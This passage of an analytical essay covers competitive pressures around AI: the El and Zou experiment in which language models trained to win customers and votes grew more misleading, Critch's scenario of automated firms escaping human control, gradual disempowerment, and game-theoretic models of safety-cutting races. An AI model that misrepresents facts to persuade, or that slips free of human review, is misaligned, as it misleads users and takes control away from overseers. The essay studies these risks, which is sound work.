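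He cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. The chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. This history shows that developers will accept less understanding and control for better performance. It is weaker evidence that selfish systems outcompete helpful ones, since the newer systems may have won simply because they were more useful.

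Selection can also favour cooperation, as it did among the bacteria. Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind altruism in nature would protect people from AI, and thinks some could backfire. For instance, AI systems that helped each other might outcompete those that didn't, while people, like the farmers of Village B, remained outside the group.

### Language models trained to win an audience

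A developer who keeps whatever model behavior wins customers may end up with a deceptive model without intending to. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for customers, votes and attention. Anyone can download and retrain these models.

Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. They used 1,024 items in each market for training and another 1,024 for testing.

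The audience was also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which played 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages about the same item, commented on them and chose one.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to produce the message that most of the characters had chosen, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the other message. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the characters thought of both messages.

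Each trained model then competed against its untrained version. The table shows how far its win rate exceeded 50%, in percentage points, so 5.9 means it won 55.9% of the time.

| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Elections | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Social media | 5.4 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

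Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems. It found them in the following percentages of messages.

| Problem | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Numbers not in the source, elections | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
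| Populist wording, elections | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Numbers not in the source, social media | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts, social media | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Every problem became more common with both methods, except that Llama added fewer numbers to its social media posts. In one post, a trained model gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article put the toll at 78 or more. In a sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone.

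The largest relative increase was 189%, for added numbers in Qwen's social media posts. Even after this increase, fewer than one post in twenty contained an added number. El and Zou call these additions disinformation, but their test counted any number that wasn't in the source, even if it was true. Populist wording, such as "take back", isn't necessarily false either.

El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. Qwen's rose by 57% with the same method, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, even though its sales barely improved.

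When El and Zou had the two trained versions of each model compete in the sales task, the versions split the customers almost evenly. If all sellers trained their models this way, each might end up with about the same share of customers as before, while customers read a larger number of misleading pitches. This would be a multipolar trap if the sellers had preferred to be honest.

Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches. El and Zou showed 38 participants 49 pairs of product descriptions, and the participants chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou treated all the choices as independent, but each participant made about 25 of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 925 independent choices would provide. They ran this check only for sales, and it measured only which description people found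 more persuasive.

A simulated customer never receives the watch case, so it cannot find out what the case is made of or leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users, who have outside knowledge, may punish invented facts and so reduce the problem. They also acknowledge that a simulated audience may simply favour its own style of writing.

To see how much the results depended on the audience, they repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won, and on average populist wording rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. But added numbers in campaign statements didn't become more or less common, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. The increases in misrepresentation and populist wording are therefore better supported than the other results.

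The experiment's use of simulated customers may also become more realistic if people let AI assistants shop for them, because sellers would then need to persuade a language model, as in the experiment.

El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's service blocked training for the election task but allowed it for the other two. Developers can thus block some uses of their models, but they lose this control once they release a model for anyone to download.

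### Firms that nobody steers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) describes robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. For example, a group of friends walking to a restaurant will usually get there even if one of them wanders off for a moment or someone else takes the lead. Critch thinks competition between automated firms could be such a process, and that it could end in human extinction.

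In his story, companies buy software that advises managers and soon does the managers' jobs. Firms that are slow to automate fall behind. The most automated firms trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction, electricity and robot manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. These firms replace nearly all their workers and give them generous retirement packages.

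At first, people get plenty of cheap goods. This makes it hard to take the firms to court, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. By the time people realise the firms are working against their interests, they depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down. The firms gradually use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch changes some details to show that they don't affect the outcome. Software might replace engineers before managers. Banks might automate to keep up with the firms instead of being left behind. Countries with loose rules might attract the automated firms and grow richer, leaving stricter countries to relax their rules or lose influence. People lose control in every version because competition keeps rewarding faster production.

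An AI system that was truly loyal to a firm's shareholders would warn them long before the air and water they need ran out, and it could help them reach an agreement with other firms. Meeting the shareholders' needs needn't cost the firm much. Suppose one firm reinvests all its profits, while a rival with the same rate of return reinvests 95% and spends the rest on its shareholders' needs. By the time the first firm has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,300-fold. Governments could also step in, since a few powerful states have authority over most of the largest companies and already regulate them for reasons much less serious than extinction.

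This is a strong objection to the story as Critch tells it. He describes the firms' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices. The firms therefore never reliably served their shareholders' interests, and part of the disaster comes from an ordinary failure to make AI systems do what their owners want.

Loyalty doesn't remove the competition between owners, though. If Ruth and Karl each had a perfectly loyal assistant to run their shop, both assistants would open the shops on Sundays unless they could make a binding agreement not to. Boards of directors could face the same problem. Reviewing an AI system's decisions every week slows a firm down, so if rivals have stopped their reviews, a board may tell its system to go ahead without them. The system would still be obeying orders, but the directors would know less about what their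 firm is doing. Every board might prefer that they all keep the reviews.

Loyal systems could help the boards negotiate an agreement and check that everyone keeps it, but they could also help firms collude against customers. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) mentions research by economists on AI agents that fix prices and divide up markets. Critch recommends both making individual systems safe and reducing competitive pressure, and thinks both are arguably necessary.

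### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. Farmers, drivers and baristas bring people coffee mainly to be paid, and their customers can pay because they do useful work too. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

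People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think this would become harder too if AI replaced human labour. A strike has little effect when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens.

Firms would automate because those that insisted on close human oversight would lose ground to competitors that did not. People would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon take, which would speed up automation. Citizens might ask the government to protect their work, but companies that profit from automation could spend some of those profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, which could bring them friendlier laws and still higher profits.

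This could happen without selfish AI systems or a sudden seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues say it could happen even if every system followed its designers' intentions.

In the milder outcome they describe, people are still well off and may even get richer, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. Rapid growth might keep people from noticing this for a long time. In the more severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

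Property and elections would still exist, so owners and voters could keep control through the law. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. It then grows tenfold, while the workers' share falls to 5%. Workers now receive 50, less than before, and owners receive 950. If the owners are people, all the income still goes to people, and a 10% tax on the owners' income, paid out to workers, would raise the workers' total to 145.

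The tax needs a government that listens to people who depend on it but contribute little to its revenue. Pensioners are an encouraging example of individuals doing well without working, since they vote, own savings and receive public money. But they live among workers, and the state still needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, many of whom have parents drawing pensions. Their example therefore can't show how secure a whole population would be if nobody needed its labour.

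Legal control could also fail even if the laws stayed in place. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to do so much work, so quickly, that people could not oversee it closely. Shareholders might then be unable to tell what their company was doing. The researchers add that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, so their income would not belong to people.

Governments have seized property and revoked rights within a few years. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the worst governments of the past relied on people, which gave those people some influence and meant that a system eventually collapsed if it failed to meet their basic needs. Automation could remove that limit. This is a good reason not to rely on existing laws alone, but it doesn't show that voters would fail to strengthen those laws while employers and governments still needed their work.

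How long people would keep their leverage depends on how AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for a decade with automation half finished, people could use the leverage they still had to secure a share of the profits and a say in how AI was used.

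## A model of a technology race won by cutting safety

Developers in a technology race compete to reach a single goal first, unlike firms that use AI, which compete for customers year after year. If two firms spend ten years on the same drug and one patents it a week before the other, the slower firm may earn nothing. A developer therefore has a strong reason to skip a safety test if doing so saves that week.

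### What economists learned from patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms that invest in research for a prize that goes to whichever firm makes the discovery first. Suppose each firm's spending would bring it a discovery once every ten years on average. Five firms working independently would then take an average of two years to produce the first discovery, so a prize that attracts more firms brings the discovery forward.

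No firm can pull ahead in Loury's model, because earlier research doesn't improve a firm's current chance of success. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) let firms gain from experience and found that even a tiny head start can then end the race. Suppose the prize is large enough to repay one firm's research but not two firms'. The firm that started earlier always has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. After that it will never quit, and the rival would lose money by continuing. The rival foresees this, so it drops out at the start.

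A firm that is behind keeps going only if it might take the lead, for instance by solving an early stage of the problem first. Firms therefore compete hard while they are nearly level, and those behind drop out when one gets far enough ahead. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) similarly found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a race with two stages.

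### Trading safety for speed

In these models, firms move faster by spending more money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies teams that can also move faster by taking risks. The paper is about a race to build the first very powerful AI, but the model applies to any technology that could harm everyone if the winner builds it carelessly.

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*.
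- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The parameter *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 10, dropping every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the largest possible difference in capability. If *μ* is 0.2, the least capable team can beat the best one by cutting its safety a little.

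The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5.

**No one knows any capability, including their own.** The teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because the team gets *s* instead of (1 − *e*)*s*. But its own AI is now less safe by *ε*, which matters in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so

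*s* = *μ* / (*en*), or 1 if this is more than 1

The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. In the example *s* is 0.75, so the risk is 25%. If both teams had taken full precautions, each could have expected a payoff of 0.5. But a team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win 56% of the time and expect a payoff of 0.508. The other team would respond by cutting its own safety, and both would end up with a safety level of 0.75 and an expected payoff of 0.375.

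**Each team knows only its own capability.** More capable teams can afford more precautions. Suppose there are two teams, and each sets its safety at *k* times its capability *x*. A team then wins with probability *x*/*μ*, so a small cut of *ε* costs it *εx*/*μ* in safety. The cut also takes it past rivals who are slightly more capable. Because scores rise by only 1 − *k* for each unit of capability, it overtakes rivals who are up to *ε*/(1 − *k*) ahead. The chance of meeting such a rival is *ε*/((1 − *k*)*μ*), and beating one is worth *ekx*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). For *n* teams, the same reasoning gives

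*s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if this is more than 1

Averaging over the winner's possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster:

- 1 − *nμ* / ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if *μ* is less than *en* − *e* + 1
- (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) otherwise

In the example, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with the highest possible capability, 1.5, chooses 0.75, the same level every team chose in ignorance, and all weaker teams choose less. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

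**Everyone knows every capability.** Now only the gap *Δ* between the two best teams matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning in that way is worth about *s* − *Δ*, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore holds back as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without inviting a challenge:

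*s* = *Δ* / *e*, or 1 if this is more than 1

The risk of disaster is

- 1 − *μ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) if *μ* is less than *e*
- 1 − *μ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) otherwise

In the example, the risk is about 52%. As in the patent races, the problem arises when rivals are close. A leader who is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% chance of disaster, but one who is a full point ahead takes no risk.

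In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if all had taken full precautions. The teams have given up safety without any of them moving ahead, so this is a multipolar trap. Rivals in a Tullock contest use up part of the prize by spending money to win it, whereas these teams reduce the chance that there will be a prize.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The formulas give these risks for *μ* = 1.5.

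| | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call the danger of knowing more an information hazard, meaning a risk that comes from true knowledge. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

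If teams already know their own capability, whether it is safer for them to know each other's too depends on enmity and on *μ*. With private knowledge, the winner takes a large risk only if its capability is low, which requires every other team to be weak too. With public knowledge, the winner takes a large risk whenever the second team is close behind. As *μ* grows, the chance that all teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 3, the risk is 15% with private knowledge and 30% with public knowledge.

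Lower enmity can reverse the order, as in the table's last row. A team that minds less if its rival wins will stop competing over a smaller deficit. But with two teams and *e* = 0.5, public knowledge is safer only while *μ* is below about 1.67. At *μ* = 2, the risk is 23% with public knowledge and 19% with private knowledge.

This isn't a strong argument for secrecy even at *μ* = 2. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can damage trust between teams, which would raise enmity. If secrecy raised *e* from 0.5 to 1, the risk would be 33%, compared with 23% under openness.

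### Fewer teams and less enmity

Less enmity never raises the risk in any of the three cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner has to give away a share *τ* of the prize, losing costs less, and the firms behave as though their enmity were

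*e* · (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

where *d* measures how much firms dislike the money going to the chosen causes, on the same scale as *e*.

Suppose two firms with *e* = 1 pledge half the prize to causes for which *d* is 0.4. Their effective enmity falls to 0.625. With public knowledge and *μ* = 1.5, the risk of disaster falls from 52% to 36%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.35, even after the donation, because the prize is more likely to exist. So every firm can benefit from signing, provided that the pledge takes effect only when all have signed. Making the winner pay is harder. Bova and colleagues accept that a firm with such powerful technology might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

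Extra teams raise the risk when capabilities are all unknown or all public, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3% when *μ* = 5, but raises it from 33% to 58% when *μ* = 1.5. Splitting a project in two to improve safety could therefore increase the risk, especially as the halves would know a good deal about each other.

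### Adding luck to the race

In the original 2013 model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. A state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, at a rate called decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 73% of the time when it is 10. As decisiveness increases without limit, the model approaches the original one.

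Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting safety then improves the odds of winning by less. It also weakens the case against openness. With *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Even without luck, the difference can be tiny. For the same *μ* and *e*, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% with either public or private knowledge. The advantage of complete ignorance over private knowledge is more robust, since ignorance was at least as safe at every level of decisiveness.

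Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both dangers with Cold War events. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Public knowledge of the Soviet total might have prevented this rush. But when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, everyone could see that it was slightly ahead. The United States sped up its programme and launched a satellite four months later.

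These cases show that the two effects are plausible, but they don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The missile case also doesn't quite match private knowledge in the model, because the Air Force had a badly mistaken estimate, while each team in the model is unsure of its rival's capability but knows the correct probabilities.

Sharing a technology has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. In the 2013 model, two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions, because either could win by cutting safety slightly more than the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that publish every advance in capability immediately. No company can get ahead by working faster, so they all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Equal capability is therefore dangerous only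 if a team can still pull ahead. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private.

### When the loser's safety matters too

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions affect safety, which suits a technology that is harmless until someone finishes it. But a laboratory can leak a virus long before it has a working weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore treat overall safety as an average of both sides' choices. If the two count equally, each side gets only half the benefit of its own precautions when it wins, and its precautions mainly help its rival when it loses.

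With two teams, no information, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, safety falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%. With *e* = 0.5, both teams still choose complete safety, so careless losers are most dangerous when the rivals are also hostile.

### When safety costs less speed

In the original model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by only half a unit, the no-information formula would give *s* = 2*μ*/(*en*), as though *μ* had doubled. Five teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5 would then choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3, and the risk would fall from 70% to 40%. Precautions that slow a team less therefore let it be safer at the same speed and give it less to gain from cutting corners. If precautions made a team faster, for example by preventing failures that would delay the project, it would not have to choose between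 safety and speed.

Going slower doesn't always make a project safer either. Gan describes a case in which the danger comes entirely from having a system in use, rather than from improving it, and safety knowledge grows at the same rate however fast development goes. A slower developer then spends more months exposed to the danger without gaining enough extra knowledge to make up for it. The 2013 model leaves this out because its only danger comes when the winner switches on the AI.

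### When a disaster is worse for some than for others

Setting *e* = 1 means that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) objects to modelling a race this way, because losing control of a superintelligent AI could be much worse than living under a rival's technological supremacy. The 2013 model can reflect this with a lower *e*. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −*C*. Rescaling these values so that a disaster is worth 0 and a win is worth 1 gives *e* = 1/(1 + *C*). If a disaster is as far below losing as losing is below winning, *e* is 0.5, and two ignorant teams with *μ* = 1.5 take no risk. The highest risks in the table therefore apply only to teams that see little difference between losing and a disaster.

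This works because a team's own precautions affect how likely the disaster is. If the risk were the same whoever won, holding back would not reduce it, so the disaster would not affect the team's decision, however bad it was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches that conclusion for a race between two countries.

Rescaling also requires a disaster to be equally bad for the winner and the loser. Suppose the loser's payoff from a disaster is 0.5 lower than the winner's, perhaps because the winner has prepared for it. Losing to a careless rival is then worse, which gives teams another reason to cut safety to win. For two ignorant teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, the benefit of winning becomes *s* + 0.5(1 − *s*). Equilibrium safety falls to 0.5, so the risk doubles from 25% to 50%.

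In the 2013 model, the risk is lower if a disaster harms only the winner, because a team that is safe from its rivals' mistakes has less reason to beat them. Five ignorant teams with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1.5 run a 40% risk when everyone suffers, but only a 20% risk when the losers keep their payoff of 0.5 whatever happens to the winner. *To regulate or not* (2019) also assumes that only the winner is harmed in its own model of an AI race, though it reports that spreading the harm to others would not change its main results.

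### Unequal enmity and a single decision

The result that nobody gets ahead depends on equal enmity. Suppose two ignorant teams race with *μ* = 1.5, one hostile (*e* = 1) and one more tolerant (*e* = 0.5). The tolerant team takes full precautions whether or not its rival does. The hostile team cuts its safety only to about 0.9, because its rival makes no cuts for it to respond to. The hostile team wins 56% of the time, and the risk of disaster is about 5.5%, compared with 25% when both teams are hostile. The tolerant team therefore makes the race far safer but reduces its own chance of winning. If the same teams raced repeatedly for resources, selection would favour the hostile one.

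A cautious team may still cut safety when its rival is less cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy.

Finally, each team in the 2013 model chooses its level of safety only once. A real developer can start carefully and cut corners when a rival catches up, or become more careful as the danger gets closer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide over time whether to use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state waits unless it catches up with the leader. A lagging state therefore won't always be reckless, even when it would gain a great deal by winning.

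## Models in which one disaster ends the race for everyone

When a disaster would destroy every competitor, even selfish competitors have a reason to be careful. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut safety despite this shared risk. In other models, rivals hold back, sometimes without any agreement. The outcome depends mainly on how much each competitor adds to the danger and whether it can respond to what the others do.

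### Which game a dangerous race is

Suppose two countries can each race to build a powerful technology or hold back. Winning is worth 1, a rival's win is worth 0.4, and a disaster is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 0.7. Each country that races adds an independent chance *q* of a disaster that destroys both. If there is no disaster, a country that races alone wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

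| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.7 | 0.4(1 − *q*) |
| Race | 1 − *q* | 0.7(1 − *q*)² |

If the rival holds back, racing is better when 1 − *q* is more than 0.7, so when *q* is below 0.30. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.7(1 − *q*) is more than 0.4, so when *q* is below about 0.43. The race can therefore be three different games, depending on *q*. Below 0.30, racing is better whatever the rival does. Between 0.30 and about 0.43, it is better to do what the rival does. Above about 0.43, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

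| *q* | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.57 | Prisoner's dilemma (*q* below 0.30) |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.30 | Stag hunt (*q* from 0.30 to 0.43) |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does (*q* above 0.43) |

Within the stag hunt, the greater the danger, the less a country needs to trust its rival before holding back. At *q* = 0.31, it should hold back only if it is at least 85% sure that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 42% at *q* = 0.35 and 11% at *q* = 0.40.

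The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once *q* reaches 1 minus the value of joint restraint. People who disagree about which game describes the AI race are therefore often disagreeing about that value. Someone who thinks a disaster would be far worse than losing the race will put joint restraint close to 1 on this scale. If they value it at 0.95, the threshold is a *q* of only 5%.

Hostility means that restraint requires more trust, but it doesn't move this boundary. Suppose a rival's win is worth 0.1 instead of 0.4, while joint restraint is still worth 0.7. Racing alone still beats joint restraint only when *q* is below 0.30. But because losing is now worse, at *q* = 0.35 a country must be 77% sure that its rival will hold back, instead of 42%, before restraint is the better choice.

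### When the danger cancels out

When *q* is above 0.43, a country holds back even if its rival races, because its own project would add a second source of danger. But if only the first project to finish can cause a disaster, the risk is *q* whether one country races or both do. Against a racing rival, racing is then worth 0.7(1 − *q*) and holding back is worth 0.4(1 − *q*), so racing is better at any *q* below 1. Making the disaster worse doesn't change this, because it lowers both payoffs by the same amount.

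*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* builds on this cancellation and concludes that two countries already in a race may deploy a technology even when each expects to lose by it, and that smaller disasters along the way would not deter them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their model covers the choice before a race starts, whereas the cancellation argument assumes the rival is already racing.

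Both results hold in the example with a single shared *q*. When *q* is above 0.30, each country does better if both hold back than if it races alone, so two countries that trust each other can stop. Neither will stop if it expects the other to continue. The cancellation argument is therefore good evidence that one side's restraint may fail, but it provides little evidence about whether the two sides could stop together.

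*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country sabotages the other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the chance of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Only the last version, which adds a growing risk of catastrophe for both countries, could create conditions for cooperation. Repeated play helped the two grocers but worsens this rivalry, so its effect depends on what the players can do to each other between rounds.

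### Racing and pacing

In these examples each country makes a single choice, but a real developer can speed up or slow down as it watches its rivals. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

- Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
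- The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead.
- A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. It represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle.
- There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster has a positive hazard, which is the rate at which it occurs per unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. The hazard may rise with the distance above the threshold.
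- A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up, because its existing systems are still in use.

If a firm's capability is *A* and its rival's is *B*, the firm earns profits at the rate *e*^(*αA* − *βB*), where *α* > *β* > 0. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, a firm that advances by 0.1 earns 22% more, and its rival earns about 10% less. If both advance by 0.1, both earn about 11% more. The race has no finish line, and a small lead brings only a modest reward.

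Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firm's position:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead may race for a while, but then it slows down or pauses to let safety or its rival catch up, unless safety is too far behind.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.

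The results are easiest to follow when the hazard is constant above the threshold. Profits grow at the rate *α* − *β* when two level firms race and at *g*(*α* − *β*) when they pace, so racing adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to growth. A constant hazard lowers the expected value of future profits just as slower growth would, so both firms do better racing together if the hazard is below that amount. Pacing can't last in this case, because either firm can get at least the payoff from racing together by racing, whatever its rival does.

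The upper cutoff comes from the case where the leader's rival always races. The leader's profits change at the rate *gα* − *β* if it stays on the threshold and grow at *α* − *β* if it races. Staying on the threshold therefore lowers its growth rate by (1 − *g*)*α*, which is more than in the first case because its rival doesn't slow down too. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, the leader does better to stay on the threshold for as long as it is ahead, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

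With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are hazards of 0.5 and 1.0.

| Hazard | Which strategies form an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, the cutoff hazards are 5% and 10% a year, and the profits of two racing firms grow by about 10% a year. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

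Between the cutoffs, the firms are much like stag hunters. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. If one unit of time is ten years, profits are discounted at 30% a year, compounded continuously. One firm is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it races at once, it gets 0.345 for each unit of its initial profit rate. If it paces until its rival catches up and both then race, it gets 0.340. By the same formulas, it would get 0.370 if its rival paced too. The leader should therefore pace only if it expects its rival to do the same.

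Pacing also has to start early. With a constant hazard of 0.8 and the same discount rate, level firms will pause only if they are less than about 0.05 above the threshold. They would cover that distance in about a year of joint racing if the model's time unit is ten years. Beyond that, the growth they would lose while waiting and the danger they would still face outweigh the benefit of becoming safe. Firms with half that discount rate would still turn back after about 2.3 years. Two developers could therefore be willing to pace at the start of a race but unwilling later, even with the same information about the danger.

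When the hazard is low, firms can't sustain pacing even if they can punish each other for racing. Suppose both firms promise to pace, and to race forever if either breaks the promise. Fudenberg and Koh show that as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible only if both firms prefer it to racing forever, which gives the same lower cutoff of 0.5. They assume that a disaster costs the firms only their own profits. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would pace at lower hazards.

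### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

AI companies can develop systems that their rivals don't see until release. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a delay *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that breaks a promise to pace can race in secret for that long and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival then starts racing too, but can't close the gap.

How much delay pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the same values for profits and safety, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formula gives these limits:

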